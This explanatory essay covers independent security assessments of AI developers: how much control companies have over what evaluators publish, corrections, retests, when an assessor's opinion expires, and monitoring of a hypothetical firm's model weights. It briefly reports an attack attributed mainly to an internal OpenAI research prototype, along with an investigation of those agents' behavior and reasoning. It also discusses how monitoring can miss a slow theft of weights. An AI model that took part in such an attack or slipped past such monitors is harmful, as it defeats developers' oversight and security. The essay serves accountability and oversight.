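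Some findings should stay secret only until the developer fixes them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Such a delay needs an end date, or a developer could keep a finding secret by never finishing the repair. Security researchers who find flaws in ordinary software commonly allow 90 days.

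### The 2026 dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations as saying both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

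Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic told Reuters that the description didn't fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work and establish a relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

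A week later Anthropic announced its terms, which divide evaluators into three tiers. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes them, drawing on a Reuters report. The table compares these terms with two OpenAI agreements, one of which covered the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

| Arrangement | Control over publication | Redactions |
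|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (includes SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit) | The evaluator needs approval to publish | Not separate from approval |
| Anthropic, second and third tiers (METR is in the third) | The evaluator can publish without approval | Anthropic can require them; the evaluator can challenge them publicly |
| OpenAI with METR and Redwood, on Hugging Face | METR and Redwood wrote and published the report | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms |
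| OpenAI with Transluce | Transluce has editorial control, but cannot publish results on internal-only models | OpenAI can request them; Transluce can say whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could hide a lot. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident attributes the attack mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. A similar ban in a report on weight security could exclude the model that thieves most want. Transluce's full findings will still reach the board committee, however.

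The Hugging Face report shows how a developer can influence a text without controlling it. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators say that OpenAI gave feedback as well as making redactions, and that they edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. OpenAI also limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators' private report had more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others. They say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the text notes it, and that they stand by their findings.

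They also admit that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgment while drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They would have had the same worry even with full control of the text. They were candid to disclose it, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been blunter.

Developers have a reasonable case for restricting what evaluators publish. Technology companies routinely forbid outside firms to publish confidential information without consent, and an evaluator new to a company may not recognise which details are sensitive. The case is stronger for weight security, because a careless sentence could help someone steal the weights. But Reuters' sources point out that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what readers need to judge a risk. More than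 200 researchers signed a letter calling for evaluators to control their own findings. According to thezvi, three researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed argued that the November terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants to.

The need for secrecy justifies giving the developer a right to redact, with an independent person to settle disputes, but not a right to approve the whole report. If ten developers had a right of approval and the four with critical reports used it to block them, the public would see only the six favourable reports. If a developer insists on approval, the assessor should at least keep the right to disclose that it completed an assessment and that the developer declined to publish it.

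### Corrections and retests

Developers should see a draft, because assessors make mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. METR sent participating companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report* a week before the planned publication date, to notify them rather than to ask for approval. It made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

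If Larkfield points out that 41 employees may open the weights, not 40, the assessor should check and correct the number. If Larkfield objects that "not shown" sounds harsh, it can publish a reply alongside the report. A record of every change Larkfield requested and how the assessor responded would let the board see whether the assessor corrected only factual errors.

Findings should stay in the report even after Larkfield repairs the flaws, each with one of four labels: open, accepted as a risk, fixed according to Larkfield, or fixed and retested by the assessor. To retest the approval system, the assessor repeats the original attack, tries variations on it, and checks that the repair hasn't broken another control. The assessor also has to find out whether anyone used the flaw before 1 June, since repairing it would not recover a stolen copy. A key release with no matching entry in the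 approval log would be a warning sign.

Faults that come and go need more retests than developers expect. Suppose the alarm had failed three of 20 trials, then passed three new ones after Larkfield repaired it. If the repair had achieved nothing and the alarm still failed 15% of the time, it would have about a 61% chance of passing all three. The assessor would need 19 trials without a failure to bring that chance below 5%.

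### When the opinion expires

The assessor's opinion describes Larkfield as it was on 30 June. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. A validity condition therefore has to be specific enough for anyone with access to check, such as "the weights remain in the three places listed" rather than "security remains strong".

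| Event | Why the opinion may no longer hold | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| A new data centre | Nobody has traced the cables, checked the drives or tested the limit there | Claims 1, 3, 4 and 5 at the new site |
| A more capable model | Its weights may be smaller, or attract stronger thieves | The objective, then claim 4 |
| A changed access system | The tests covered the old program | Claim 2, including the attempts to break the approval rule |
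| A security incident | An attacker may have found something that the assessor missed | The affected route, and any route that relies on the same controls |
| A stronger adversary | $1 million may buy skills or AI tools that it didn't buy before | The objective, the red-team test and the compression estimate |

The model's size matters as much as its capability. Suppose Larkfield replaces its model with a better one whose weights take up 500 GB. A copy compressed fourfold is 125 GB, so a thief who takes 1 GB a day without setting off the alarm would have all of it in 125 days. The fourth claim would then be false, even though every control still worked as before.

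Automatic expiry matters because Larkfield would otherwise decide whether a change was important, probably while hurrying to launch the model that caused it. The contract can require Larkfield to report any listed event to the assessor within five working days, and let the assessor withdraw its opinion publicly if Larkfield doesn't. The contract should also set a final expiry date, in case nobody notices that a condition has failed.

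A public notice of expiry can help a thief by revealing a weakness, as in "Opinion suspended because the approval rule is not working." The board and regulator should get the reason at once. The public notice can state just that the opinion is under review, and the explanation can follow after the repair or by a fixed date.

### Annual audits and continuous monitoring

If events of this kind happened at random, once every four months on average, an opinion would have about a 47% chance of still being valid after three months and a 5% chance after a year. An annual audit would then leave readers relying on an outdated opinion for most of the year.

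Reviews also take time to appear. On 8 May, METR published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and on 5 November it published its review of the same section in the August report. A gap of more than two months may be reasonable for a careful review, but a developer can change a great deal in that time.

Continuous monitoring detects lapses much faster than periodic audits. If an engineer switches off Larkfield's two-person rule for six hours, an hourly automatic check will detect it. An assessor who looked at the setting at one random moment in the year would have a one in 1,460 chance of catching it. An assessor might find the lapse in the settings history at the next audit, but by then a thief could have had the weights for months.

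But software checks only what it has been set up to check. It won't reveal why employees approve requests so quickly, or that a research team has rented a server nobody listed. It also produces false alarms. If Larkfield monitored 50 conditions and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, staff would face at least one on about 40% of days, and might start to ignore alarms.

Brundage and colleagues recommend combining both methods with reviews after major events. Larkfield's assessor could interview staff, visit the data centre and run the red team once a year, while software monitored the approval rule, the limit on outgoing data and the list of copies. A new model or a break-in would prompt an immediate review. If Larkfield could not afford all this, it should probably shorten the annual audit before giving up the event-triggered reviews, because even a thorough audit is of little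 use once the audited system no longer exists.

### Questions to ask about a published statement

Most people will never see the report, or even its redacted version. They will see a sentence on a website, perhaps "Independent experts have confirmed that Larkfield's security controls work as designed". Larkfield could defend that sentence, even though its assessor declined to give an opinion on whether the controls are enough. A customer, journalist or legislator should ask:

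1. Which attackers does the claim cover, and with how much money, time and inside help?
2. Did the assessor judge whether the controls are enough, or only whether they work?
3. Which models and sites did the assessment cover, and did it include unreleased models?
4. Which of the four opinions did the assessor give, and who wrote the summary?
5. What did the assessor ask to see and not get?
6. Who chose and paid the assessor, and could the developer have blocked the report?
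7. Did any of the experts disagree, and why?
8. Which flaws remain open, and who confirmed that the others are fixed?
9. When did the period under review end, and what has changed since?
10. What would make the opinion expire, and who would tell the public?
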